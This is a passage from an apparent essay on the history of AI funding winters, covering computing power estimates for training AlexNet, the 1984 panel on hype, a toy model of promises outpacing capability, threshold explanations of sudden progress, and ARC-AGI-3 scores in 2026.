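| Machine | Basis of the estimate | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Sun workstation, 1989 | Three days for the Bell Labs digit network | 59,000 years |
| Personal computer, 1990 | 1 MIPS | 15,000 years |
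| AI laboratory's computer, 2000 | 1,000 MIPS | 15 years |
| Ordinary processor, about 2000 | 800 times slower than one GPU | 24 years |
| Two GPUs, 2012 | Reported by Krizhevsky and colleagues | 5 to 6 days |

The Sun estimate is the least certain. It assumes that the digit network needed 64 billion operations, a figure calculated from its size and the number of examples it processed. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 trillion operations would reduce the result from 59,000 years to about 2,500. The factor of 800 for 2000 is the product of the two speed ratios that Cireşan and colleagues give, and assumes that AlexNet's newer GPUs were no faster than theirs. All the estimates ignore memory, although AlexNet's weights alone occupy 240 megabytes, far more than a personal computer had in 1990.

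The training was impractical in 1990 under any choice of assumptions. By 2000 it was conceivable but pointless, because a laboratory that started the run on one typical computer would have finished around 2015 at the earliest. It could have used many computers at once, but Cireşan and colleagues note that slow communication between machines made this difficult. Hooker describes a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four GPUs. A rich enough company could therefore overcome the shortage of computing power by buying more processors, but few AI laboratories could afford to.

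### Separating the causes

In March 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy measured how much modern techniques alone would have improved the Bell Labs digit network. The original pictures had apparently been lost, so he used the same number of digits from a later collection, shrunk to the same size. He then rebuilt the network and added modern techniques one after another. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) adapted his experiment for teaching.

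| Network | Passes through the data | Errors on 2,007 test digits |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| + modern measure of error | 23 | 87 |
| + modern rule for adjusting weights | 23 | 72 |
| + pictures randomly shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| + dropout and a simpler function f | 80 | 32 |

Dropout switches off some neurons at random during training, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Together the changes removed about 60 percent of the errors. They would have raised the training time in 1989 from three days to almost twelve, which Bell Labs could have managed. A lack of ideas, as well as of computing power, therefore held the network back. Karpathy seems to have chosen his changes while watching the test results, which probably exaggerates the gain slightly.

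He also trained the rebuilt network on 50,000 pictures instead of 7,291, without the modern techniques, and got 54 errors. More data and modern techniques together reduced the errors to 24. The larger run made 100 passes through the data, so it processed about 30 times as many examples as the original. On the Sun workstation it would have taken about three months. Bell Labs would have needed more computing time to use more data.

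Karpathy soon ran out of easy improvements and concluded that further progress would have required a larger network and a bigger computer. His laptop also made the search for improvements much easier. It trained the original network in 90 seconds, so he could have tried 100 variations in two and a half hours, compared with 300 days on the Sun.

GPUs were not the only reason for AlexNet's success, because labelled pictures and better training techniques arrived at the same time. Earlier collections had tens of thousands of pictures, while ImageNet, which Fei-Fei Li's group released in 2009, had about 14 million. Li calculated that labelling them with student helpers would take more than 18 years, but an online marketplace for small jobs cut this to two. AlexNet also used dropout and a simpler function f, which in one test made a smaller network learn six times as fast. These were probably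 necessary too, since Krizhevsky and colleagues found that without dropout their network overfitted badly, meaning that it memorised its training pictures instead of learning general patterns. But the winners in 2010 and 2011 also had ImageNet's pictures, and their support vector machines improved little from one year to the next. The sixfold gain in learning speed is also much smaller than the gap between AlexNet's GPUs and a typical computer of 2000, which was a thousandfold or more. Faster hardware was therefore not sufficient, but the other advances do not show that AlexNet could have succeeded without it.

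### Modern networks on vintage computers

Hobbyists have recently tested whether old computers could have trained modern networks if anyone had known how. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) reports on a programmer who trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on a PDP-11 minicomputer. The network has only 1,216 weights and learns to reverse a sequence of eight digits. According to summaries on daily.dev, the program fits in 32 kilobytes of memory and learns the task in about 350 steps. This takes five and a half minutes on one PDP-11 model and about three and a half on a faster one from 1979. Tom's Hardware's *Veteran Windows dev shows off AI running on 47-year-old PDP11* describes a demonstration on a PDP-11 with a 6 MHz processor.

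Another programmer got a transformer with 25,000 weights to run on a Commodore 64, a home computer of the 1980s. adunk's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters* gives its speed as about 60 seconds per token (a word or part of a word). If the time per weight stayed the same, a network with a billion weights would take about four weeks per token, even on a Commodore 64 with enough memory to run it.

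These projects support McCarthy's view to the extent that they show the basic calculations do not require a fast machine. A researcher in 1979 who knew about transformers could have trained a tiny one. However, reversing digits is useful only as a demonstration, since a conventional program can do it in a few lines. The task also has an unlimited supply of correct examples, unlike recognising photographs. AlexNet has almost 50,000 times as many weights as the PDP-11 network.

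The demonstrations also leave out the effort of discovering the method. The PDP-11 programmer already knew that transformers work, tested the design with modern software and tuned the training step size by hand for each layer. A researcher in 1979 would have had to find the right design among many bad ones, with little reason to expect that a network that reversed eight digits would become useful at a larger scale.

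### Hooker's hardware lottery

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Her main example of an idea that lost is neural networks. Most of their essential components existed by 1989, but the processors of the time were poor at the parallel multiplications neural networks needed. Chip makers had little reason to build specialized processors, which would soon have fallen behind general-purpose ones, as Lisp machines did.

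Software also put neural networks at a disadvantage. Lisp and Prolog, the languages most AI students learned, suited logic and if-then rules but were awkward for neural networks. Hooker thinks this helps explain why hand-written symbolic programs stayed popular for so long. Researchers took the poor results of neural networks as evidence against the idea, although the tools were part of the cause.

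Her argument fits the case of Cireşan and colleagues' network, which would have needed ten years of computing in the late 1990s. But she overstates it when she writes that networks with several layers could not be trained on ordinary processors. Bell Labs trained one in three days, and the research led to a commercial product. Hardware limited how large the networks could be, and therefore which problems they could solve.

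The argument also poses a problem for the view that a shortage of compute caused the second winter. Symbolic AI had won Hooker's hardware lottery by the mid-1980s, with its own languages and even its own workstations, yet it lost its funding after 1987. Hooker's theory explains well why neural networks did not replace symbolic AI sooner, but having suitable hardware did not protect symbolic AI when its customers were disappointed.

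### What neural networks imply about 1974 and 1987

Computers in 1974 could not have trained AlexNet, but they might have trained a useful digit reader. If a PDP-10 needed ten instructions per operation, it could have performed the 64 billion operations for the Bell Labs network in about a week, provided nobody else used it. That would have been expensive but not absurd. The bigger obstacles were that hardly anyone knew of backpropagation and that the leading AI laboratories had turned away from neural networks after Minsky and Papert's book, so faster computers would have helped little.

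Researchers were trying neural networks by 1987, when the first Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, later the field's main meeting, took place. The market for expert systems began to collapse at about the same time. Companies and DARPA were mostly paying for other kinds of AI, so the slowness of neural networks could not have been why they withdrew their funding.

The shortage of computing power probably did more to prolong the second winter than to start it. With the hardware of 2012, neural networks could have been a better option for disappointed sponsors. But a sponsor who switched to neural networks in 1987 would have waited nine years for a cheque reader and 25 years for AlexNet. DARPA had planned only five years for the first stage of Strategic Computing.

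## How funding can collapse while capability rises

How long a sponsor will wait depends partly on what researchers have told it to expect. If promises grow faster than results, the sponsor becomes more disappointed every year even though the programs keep improving. It can then cut funding while hardware is still advancing. Leading AI researchers discussed this danger in public three years before the second winter.

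### The 1984 panel

*The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of the panel at which Drew McDermott of Yale described an AI winter. He set his worst case five years ahead, but thought neither it nor a milder version very likely. The worst case came true only in part. DARPA cancelled its self-driving vehicle within four years, but Japan kept funding the Fifth Generation project until 1994.

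The transcript contains no agreed prediction of a chain reaction in which researchers lose confidence, the press turns pessimistic, funders cut their support and serious research ends, though later accounts often credit the panel with one. Roger Schank, also of Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and worried about big business. Large companies were setting up AI groups with staff who had barely studied the subject. He expected these groups to disappoint their companies, whose presidents would then complain to officials near the top of the Defense Department, above the people at DARPA who understood the research.

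John McDermott, who had developed XCON, doubted that disappointment would lead to funding cuts. Customers might expect too much of AI programs, think them easy to build, assume that every project would succeed or believe that a finished system would never make mistakes, but he thought they would simply become better informed as long as enough projects were useful. An audience member objected that much of the big money for AI was going to companies that trained their staff with a book and a tutorial, and that these companies did have high expectations.

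Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly predicted a shakeout among makers of AI machines and expert systems, but wrongly predicted that government funding would continue. When asked whether DARPA might drop speech recognition again, as it had in the 1970s, he said there was no chance. He had not been at the agency then, but he believed from talking to colleagues that it had cut the programme in favour of newer projects while keeping most of its AI research.

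Computing power came up mainly when B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State criticised the belief that AI only needed to run more rules on faster machines. Schank said someone from DARPA had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on.

### How promises escalate

*Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (Garvey, 2018) quotes Moravec's recollection of "a web of increasing exaggeration" before DARPA's cuts of the 1970s. By his account, researchers delivered much less than their first proposals promised. When they applied again, they felt they could not promise less than before, so they promised more. He said people at DARPA eventually decided to teach some of them a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

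Moravec's account appeared in a 1993 book, long after the events, but Patrick Winston, the director of MIT's AI laboratory, had said something similar before the second winter. He told Fortune in 1982 that researchers had become locked into exaggeration "when it was difficult to get funding for AI" (quoted in Muehlhauser's 2016 study of past AI forecasts). Winston's version partly reverses the order, because the shortage of money came before the exaggeration. Both accounts could be right, since a funding cut gives researchers a reason to promise more, which leads to the next disappointment.

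Neither version rules out slow computers as a cause of the poor results, and Moravec himself considered the PDP-10 far too weak. DARPA felt cheated because researchers had promised results that they may have lacked the computing power to deliver.

Officials inflated promises too. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to develop new technology and then find uses for it. People at the agency doubted they could sell this plan in Washington, so DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, helped build the pitch for Strategic Computing around three military systems.

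Garvey argues that threats, like promises, can attract money. Feigenbaum praised Japan's Fifth Generation project as an invited speaker in Tokyo in 1981, then toured American universities at his own expense to warn about it. After Strategic Computing began, someone at a conference about the program said it was already a success because "We've got the money."

Better hardware can raise expectations. Muehlhauser cites a 1984 Fortune article in which Minsky and Schank said that expert systems mostly used 20-year-old programming techniques that had become practical because computing was cheaper. If they were right, falling computer prices helped start the boom in which the industry made promises it later failed to keep.

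### The hype cycle

The research company Gartner turned this pattern into a general model, the hype cycle. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, lists its five stages: an innovation trigger, a peak of inflated expectations, a trough of disillusionment, a slope of enlightenment and a plateau of productivity. *A model for picking technology winners?*, a review of a book on the model, attributes the trough to early customers who buy because of publicity and industry gossip. Recovery comes as the technology becomes more reliable and customers learn where it is useful.

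Companies abandoned expert systems as stand-alone products, but Senator notes that rule-based processing became a feature of Oracle and other databases. Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that companies in the 1990s sold the same basic idea under the name "business logic". The technology's recovery did not restore AI's reputation or funding.

The hype cycle is much weaker as a forecasting tool. Dedehayir and Steinert note in *The hype cycle model* (2016) that the cycle's claimed ability to forecast matters to organisations planning their marketing. Critics object that it lacks evidence and that not every technology follows the pattern. AI as a whole had at least two peaks, and computer chess improved for forty years with no obvious trough. The five stages also have no fixed lengths, so someone who correctly identified a peak in 1984 could not have used the model to predict whether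 funding would fall in 1987 or 1995.

Sociologists have studied why people make inflated promises. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, are among the European scholars who treat expectations as shaping research, not only as forecasts that turn out right or wrong. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argue that promises give many technical ventures their momentum. Promises matter most before a product reaches the market, when investment has to continue although nobody has yet shown that it is useful.

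AI was in that position for decades. Its researchers could have avoided disappointing DARPA by promising less, but they might then have received less money from the start. The problem also occurs outside computing. Brown describes people in the life sciences as buffeted between hype and disappointment, sometimes in quick succession.

### A small model of the promise gap

A simple model can show how funding might collapse repeatedly while capability rises. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that capability starts at 10 and rises by 0.5 a year, while promises also start at 10 but grow by 10 percent a year. After t years the gap between them is

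10 × 1.1^t − (10 + 0.5t).

Funders cut their support when the gap exceeds 5. Researchers then lower their promises to what they can do, funding resumes, and promises start growing again at the same rate.

| Year | Promises | Capability | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | Funding begins |
| 3 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 1.8 | Funding continues |
| 6 | 17.7 | 13.0 | 4.7 | Funding continues |
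| 7 | 19.5 | 13.5 | 6.0 | First cut; promises fall to 13.5 |
| 11 | 19.8 | 15.5 | 4.3 | Funding continues |
| 12 | 21.7 | 16.0 | 5.7 | Second cut |

Capability never falls, and it is higher at each funding cut than at any earlier time. The second boom is shorter because 10 percent of a higher starting point is a larger yearly increase.

This model is consistent with exponential progress in hardware. In chess, each doubling of speed added a roughly constant number of rating points. If each doubling adds one unit of capability and speed doubles every two years, capability rises by 0.5 units a year, the rate assumed here. Computers are then about 11 times as fast at the first cut as at the start, and 64 times as fast at the second.

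Faster progress delays the first cut, which comes in year 10 if capability rises by 1 a year and in year 13 if it rises by 1.5. With these numbers, slower growth in promises delays it even more. If capability still rises by only 0.5 a year but promises grow by 5 percent instead of 10, funding lasts until year 18. A shortage of computing power could therefore bring a winter forward by slowing the growth in capability, though the winter's date also depends on the promises.

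In the model, funding returns as soon as researchers lower their promises, so it doesn't reproduce a lasting winter. Garvey argues that AI researchers lost credibility in the 1970s, after which sponsors no longer believed their promises. Sponsors may need years of good results before they trust a field again.

### Comparing the model with the cases

If the model is right, a cut should follow a growing gap between promises and results.

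| Case | What was promised | What hardware did | What triggered the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI, 1973 | General methods for intelligent behaviour | Improved slowly | A critical report, which the funder may have wanted |
| DARPA speech recognition, 1976 | Over 90% of sentences understood, with a limited vocabulary and grammar | Was too slow for practical use, as planners expected | Unclear; the programme had met its targets |
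| Lisp machines, from 1987 | The best way to run Lisp | Ordinary chips caught up | Customers bought cheaper computers |
| Expert systems, from 1987 | A replacement for scarce experts | Became much cheaper | High maintenance costs |
| DARPA's land vehicle, 1988 | 60 km/h on roads | Improved, but new machines arrived late | A critical review and changes of leadership |
| Fifth Generation, 1994 | Very fast machines for logical inference | Workstations overtook much special hardware | No early cut; the project ended |
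| Neural networks, from 1969 | Machines that learn to recognise patterns | Was too slow for large networks | A mathematical critique and competition from symbolic AI |
| Computer chess | A world champion within ten years | Improved throughout | No comparable cut |

Expert systems best show that greater technical capability does not necessarily solve a customer's problem. Their sellers offered to replace expensive experts, but customers found that they had to hire more experts. Senator adds that even a program that did its job well could disappoint, because the job was often only a small part of a professional's work. A perfect diagnostic program would have saved doctors little time, since they spend little of it on diagnosis.

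The land vehicle fits the simple model less well. It passed the scheduled tests it took but was far slower than originally promised, so the size of the gap depends on whether one judges it by those tests or by the original plan. Speech recognition contradicts the model, because its researchers kept their written promise and still lost their funding. Lisp machines also worked as advertised, but something cheaper replaced them.

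Computer chess kept its support despite a missed prediction. Garvey recounts that Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world champion within ten years. They were wrong by about thirty years, yet chess programs kept getting better machines to run on. Steadily rising ratings may have protected the work by making its progress visible to anyone. Computer manufacturers also wanted the publicity, which helped.

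The model also leaves out causes that have little to do with AI. Congress changed DARPA's mandate, and Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, names Reagan-era budget cuts as one reason DARPA scaled back Strategic Computing. The model could represent such events by lowering the gap that funders will tolerate. If a new law reduces the limit from 5 to 2 in year 4, when the gap is 2.6, the cut comes immediately instead of three years later, even though researchers have promised no more than usual and achieved no less. An investigator would find unmet promises at the time of the cut and could easily mistake them for its whole cause.

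Haigh notes that funding for AI in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Korean and American researchers could read the same disappointing results, and computers were getting faster everywhere, so national politics and budgets probably explain much of the difference in funding.

### Conference attendance after 1986

Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply during the second winter, from a peak in 1986 to a low around 1999, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM. It did not fully recover until the early 2010s. The decline therefore began before the market for Lisp machines collapsed and before DARPA gave up on its land vehicle.

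The decline also continued through the years when AI researchers finally got much faster computers. By Carnegie Mellon's figures, the power of a laboratory's computers doubled every year from 1990, making them about 500 times as powerful by 1999. Programs improved too. *Artificial Intelligence*, a magazine report on a 1994 conference, describes a reading coach that children said they preferred to a real teacher, and remarkable success in translating restricted texts such as company manuals. Deep Blue beat Kasparov two years before attendance reached its lowest point.

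These figures are strong evidence that interest can fall while hardware and results improve, but they are a less reliable measure of research. By 1984 the main American conference already felt like a trade show, and Schank wanted another conference without booths or tutorials. Many of the people who stopped coming were probably selling or buying products. Haigh found no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses or that many established professors left the field, although grants became harder to get.

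### Measuring hype before a collapse

People often use "hype" to mean promises that failed, so they can identify it with confidence only afterwards. War on the Rocks says that Strategic Computing "over-promised and under-delivered", which is a fair summary of its vehicle but doesn't help anyone recognise the next such programme. If every funding cut counts as proof of earlier hype, no evidence could count against hype as the explanation.

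People looking back also tend to quote the most extravagant predictions. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years. Muehlhauser reports that Minsky denied having said it, and that the article contains many errors. In 1960 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in some kinds of manual work, problem solving and personal service.

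A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence, because it records expectations just before the British cuts. Muehlhauser reports that 27 percent expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years and 42 percent in more than 50 years. Most therefore did not expect success soon, although they may have written more optimistic proposals. The survey makes it doubtful that the whole field believed its most famous predictions.

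Muehlhauser thinks that by the 1980s the excitement was mainly about useful programs for narrow tasks, and he found only three published individual forecasts of roughly human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. A missed deadline for human-level AI therefore cannot explain the second winter. The relevant promises are the ones that companies and DARPA paid for.

Critics warned of exaggeration in advance. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected to Simon and Newell's predictions in 1958, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique in 1965 that Muehlhauser considers largely correct. ARPA kept paying for years after both. Warnings in 1982 and 1984 came much closer to a collapse, but sponsors could not have known from the warnings alone which ones were early.

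Senator's treatment of the current boom has a similar limitation. He places generative AI just below the peak of the hype cycle and counts 264 papers on large language models at a leading conference in 2025, up from two in 2023. These counts measure attention, which would rise whether or not the expectations were justified. He thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, a gradual return to realism, or a transformation of the world that meets or exceeds expectations. Observers can't tell which of these will follow without knowing what the technology will achieve.

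A better measure would compare dated promises with test results. Researchers would state in each proposal what a program will do, by when and at what cost, and someone else would test it. Analysts would also survey sponsors regularly about what they expect, since sponsors may believe more than researchers have promised. They would have to decide in advance how large a gap predicts a funding cut. The sample would also have to include projects that kept their funding despite large gaps, as computer chess did, and projects that lost it after meeting their targets, as speech recognition did.

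## Does crossing a compute threshold explain sudden progress?

In a threshold model, a steadily growing input has little visible effect until it passes a certain level. If AI works this way, computers could have improved for decades without leading to results that would impress sponsors, and researchers could then have succeeded quite suddenly. But at least four mechanisms can produce this pattern, and only one of them requires a minimum amount of computing below which nothing works.

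### A minimum amount of computing

Suppose a task is impossible below a certain speed. If existing computers are too slow by a factor of F and speed doubles every T years, researchers must wait

T × log2(F) years.

The table applies this to estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain, starting from a 1 MIPS machine.

| Estimate | Requirement (MIPS) | Doublings | Wait at two years each | Wait at one year each |
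|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 1 million | 19.9 | 40 years | 20 years |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10 million | 23.3 | 47 years | 23 years |
| Moravec, 1998 | 100 million | 26.6 | 53 years | 27 years |
| Sandberg, 1998 | 10 billion | 33.2 | 66 years | 33 years |

Counted from 1976, the wait in the top row ends in 2016 or 1996. Moravec expected only ten years because he thought he could get a factor of a thousand immediately. For $1,000, a bulk buyer could assemble a microcomputer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million dollars already bought a thousand of them. He expected falling prices to provide the other factor of a thousand, with a hundredfold gain in the first five years and a tenfold gain in the next five. At the rate Nordhaus found for the 1970s, five years brought only a threefold gain. The plan also depended on dividing the work among a huge number of processors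 without losing much speed to communication, and Moravec later learned from the Connection Machine how hard that was.

Moravec's estimate of the computing power needed to match the brain also rose a hundredfold. In the 1970s he compared switching operations in brains and circuits, but by the 1980s he was starting from the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. According to Moravec, the retina detects about a million edges or movements ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives 100 million MIPS. He says he had earlier scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave a tenth as much.

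Anders Sandberg, who commented on the 1998 paper alongside Hanson, doubted that the retina was a good guide to the rest of the brain and preferred to count neurons. By his count, the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, which implies 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's figure might therefore be too small, but his estimate implies that it was too large. He got 10 billion MIPS by another method, counting the signals that pass between groups of neurons. Moravec replied that one neuron with ten thousand connections might do the work of fifty small ones, so volume was the better measure. He accepted that the retina could be either more or less efficient than other brain tissue.

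These estimates differ by up to a factor of 10,000, or 27 years of progress if computing power doubles every two years. Even a tenfold error moves the date by more than six years, longer than ARPA's whole speech programme. No sponsor could have used such an estimate to decide how long to keep paying. Much later forecasts had the same problem. Moravec's figure of 500 MIPS for a robot's computer in 1998 implies a 200,000-fold shortfall, which hardware would close in 2016 if it doubled in power every year, and in 2033 if it doubled every two years.

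Most AI projects tried to reproduce far less than a whole human mind. Moravec listed what robot vision could do in real time at different computing speeds. A robot could follow a white line at 1 MIPS (million instructions per second), complex grey patches at 10, and roads at 100. At 1,000 MIPS it could form a rough three-dimensional picture of its surroundings, and at 10,000 it could find objects in clutter. He compared growing computing power to a flood that covers the lowlands of arithmetic first, then the foothills of chess and theorem proving, and the peaks of social interaction last.

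If a hundred tasks had thresholds spread evenly over twenty doublings of compute, five tasks would become possible with every doubling. Each success would look sudden to the people working on that task, but the field would advance steadily. Scattered thresholds can therefore explain why one sponsor saw no results for years, but not why support for many kinds of AI fell at about the same time.

Few of these minimums are strict, because a slow computer can run for longer. Moravec's object-finding programs needed 10,000 MIPS to keep up with a robot, but a 10 MIPS machine could run them in about an hour. Memory sets a stricter limit. Computers have generally had about a megabyte for each MIPS, so a typical 1 MIPS machine could not have held AlexNet's 240 megabytes of weights. Memory would have to double about eight times to reach that size, which takes about 16 years.

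The minimum compute also depends on the method. Moravec thought Deep Blue supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue ran at 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate, and he thought the champion might plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But Hippke's modern program reached the same level in simulation at 68 MIPS, which by Moravec's reasoning would mean the champion used less than a millionth of his brainpower. Better programming had halved the compute required about 15 times, equivalent to 30 years of Moore's law.

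Until someone succeeds, it is impossible to tell whether a program fails because it runs too slowly or because it uses the wrong method. In 1976, McCarthy doubted that even a billionfold increase in computing power would be enough. With computing power doubling every two years, that increase would have taken until 2036, so his doubt could not be tested before then. The best evidence for a real minimum of computing power is DARPA's 1983 estimate of what vehicle vision would need, which roughly matched the computers in the much faster vehicles of two decades later.

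### Steady progress past a fixed bar

Steady progress can look sudden when people notice only whether a program has passed a fixed threshold, as they did when a computer beat the world chess champion. The same thing happens when a customer needs a certain level of accuracy. If a program's error rate starts at 40 percent and halves every four years, it reaches 5 percent after twelve years. A customer who can tolerate at most 5 percent buys nothing until then, although the program has improved at the same rate throughout.

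The threshold can be a price instead of a level of quality. Moravec thought in 1998 that nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when people were so plentiful, and that such machines would make economic sense only when they cost about $1,000. The price would have to fall by a factor of 20,000, which takes 14 years if it halves every year and 29 if it halves every two. Throughout the 1980s, IBM's overnight speech program could run, but only on computers too expensive for it to make economic sense.

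Progress can also speed up once a technology's price falls far enough. Moravec observed in 1976 that the price of electronics usually fell tenfold in five years, but could fall a hundredfold when a product, such as the transistor radio or pocket calculator, became cheap enough for a mass market. Graphics processors later followed a similar path because of demand from gamers. In these cases progress accelerates, whereas computer chess improved steadily until a program beat the champion.

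The Lisp machine market collapsed once ordinary chips could run Lisp as well for less money. Here, crossing a threshold led to a decline instead of sudden progress. This is the only case in which such a crossing helps to date part of a downturn, and it was caused by cheap computing rather than a shortage of computing.

### One method overtaking another

Two methods may both improve with computing power, but at different rates. The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The established method starts with an error rate of 50 percent, and its errors fall by a tenth with every tenfold increase in computing power. The new method starts at 90 percent, and its errors fall by three-tenths each time.

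| Computing power | Years, at two years per doubling | Established method's errors | Newcomer's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 10 | 7 | 45% | 63% |
| 100 | 13 | 41% | 44% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 36% | 31% |
| 10,000 | 27 | 33% | 22% |

The newer method overtakes the established one after about fifteen years. Until then, a sponsor who compares results will reasonably choose the established method. If researchers keep testing both, the best available error rate starts to fall faster at the crossover but doesn't drop suddenly. It does drop suddenly if nobody tries the newer method for a while and someone then returns to it. Someone who returned to it after 27 years would cut the best error rate from 33 to 22 percent at once.

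Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured such a difference between two kinds of neural network for language, the transformer and the older LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest standard in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The researchers estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77-fold at the scale of training used in 2017, the year it was invented.

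The transformer was ahead at every scale measured, so these measurements do not show the two lines crossing, but its lead was much smaller at small scales. Gundlach and colleagues fitted their trends to runs of 10^16 operations or more. A 1 MIPS computer that performed one operation per instruction would need over 300 years for even the smallest of those runs. A researcher in the 1980s who had thought of the transformer might therefore have found little reason to prefer it.

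Other improvements help about equally at every scale. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the rule for adjusting a network's weights, the gain in efficiency stayed roughly constant as the amount of computation grew. Researchers can find improvements like this on a small machine. Slow computers therefore make some good ideas much harder to find than others. This partly supports Moravec's claim that faster machines would have let researchers compare methods that were impractical in 1976.

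The rise of neural networks fits this mechanism better than it fits a strict minimum of computing power. They could already read postcodes in 1989, but they overtook support vector machines on photographs only when AlexNet had far more computing power and pictures. Similarly, statistical speech recognition was slower than its rivals in 1974 but had more to gain from faster machines and larger collections of text.

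### All-or-nothing scores

A jump can also come from how people measure performance. Suppose a program must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^20.

| Accuracy per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97.5% | 60% |
| 99% | 82% |

When accuracy per step rises from 80 to 95 percent, errors per step fall by a factor of four, but completed tasks rise about thirtyfold. A sponsor who looks only at completed tasks sees almost no progress at first, then rapid progress.

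DARPA's land vehicle had this problem. It produced 238 descriptions of the road in its first kilometre. If each had been right 99 percent of the time and a single mistake had put the vehicle in a ditch, it would have completed that kilometre in about one run in eleven. At 99.9 percent, it would have completed it in almost four runs in five. The real vehicle could survive some mistakes because it checked each description against earlier ones.

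In practice, errors also tend to cluster. Harpy got 3 percent of words wrong. If those errors had been independent, it would have got about 81 percent of seven-word sentences fully right, but the steering committee reported 91 percent. Multiplying the probabilities can therefore exaggerate how suddenly a program becomes useful.

Researchers have argued about this effect in modern language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper plots results on tasks such as arithmetic against training compute. Models often scored near chance until a certain scale and then improved sharply. The paper acknowledges that strict scoring might hide gradual improvement.

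Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that sudden gains usually came from the way researchers scored the tests. Over 92 percent of the apparent emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scores. When they gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct sums, the improvement became smooth. They also made ordinary image networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsher score.

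Scoring methods do not explain every sudden jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until they predicted text well enough, even when scoring gave partial credit. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. On some tasks, each run either learned the skill or failed, and the chance of success rose gradually with model size. Training only one model of each size could therefore show a sudden jump.

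Schaeffer and colleagues are probably right about most of the published examples, but their argument matters less to a customer than to a scientist. A program that gets 19 of 20 steps right may be useless to someone who needs all 20. Partial credit mainly helps in deciding whether to keep funding the work, because it can show progress before the program is useful.

### How often technology jumps

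AI Impacts, which found no large jump in computer chess, also looked for jumps in the wider history of technology. It measured each one by how many years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly exceeded a century on at least one measure, including the first nuclear weapons and the discovery of a new class of superconductors. Another 53 were smaller or less certain.

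The researchers looked for trends likely to contain jumps, so these counts overstate how common jumps are. Nuclear weapons and the new superconductors also relied on physical effects that earlier products had not used, not just on more of the same input. A sudden leap from a gradual increase in computing power is therefore a poor default assumption, though a few real cases show that it shouldn't be ruled out.

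### ARC-AGI-3 in 2026

The most dramatic recent jump is on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal themselves. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people solved all 135 environments, while the best AI model scored 0.37 percent. The foundation later revised the best score at release to 0.5 percent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7 percent on ARC Prize's standard test setup.

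Part of the steepness comes from the scoring. For each level a model completes, it receives

(human actions / model's actions)^2,

up to a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs five times as many actions gets 4 percent for the level, one that needs twice as many gets 25 percent, and one that matches the human gets 100 percent. The Decoder adds that the foundation planned to stop models at about five times the human count, so a slightly less efficient model would get nothing. Reducing its actions fivefold could then take it from almost nothing to full marks.

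The scores look much more regular when converted to odds, which are the score divided by the difference between 100 percent and the score. The intermediate figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and newsletter writer Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

| Model | Score | Odds | Increase in odds over the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at release, March | 0.5% | 0.005 | – |
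| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | 0.015 | 3.0-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 0.085 | 5.6-fold |
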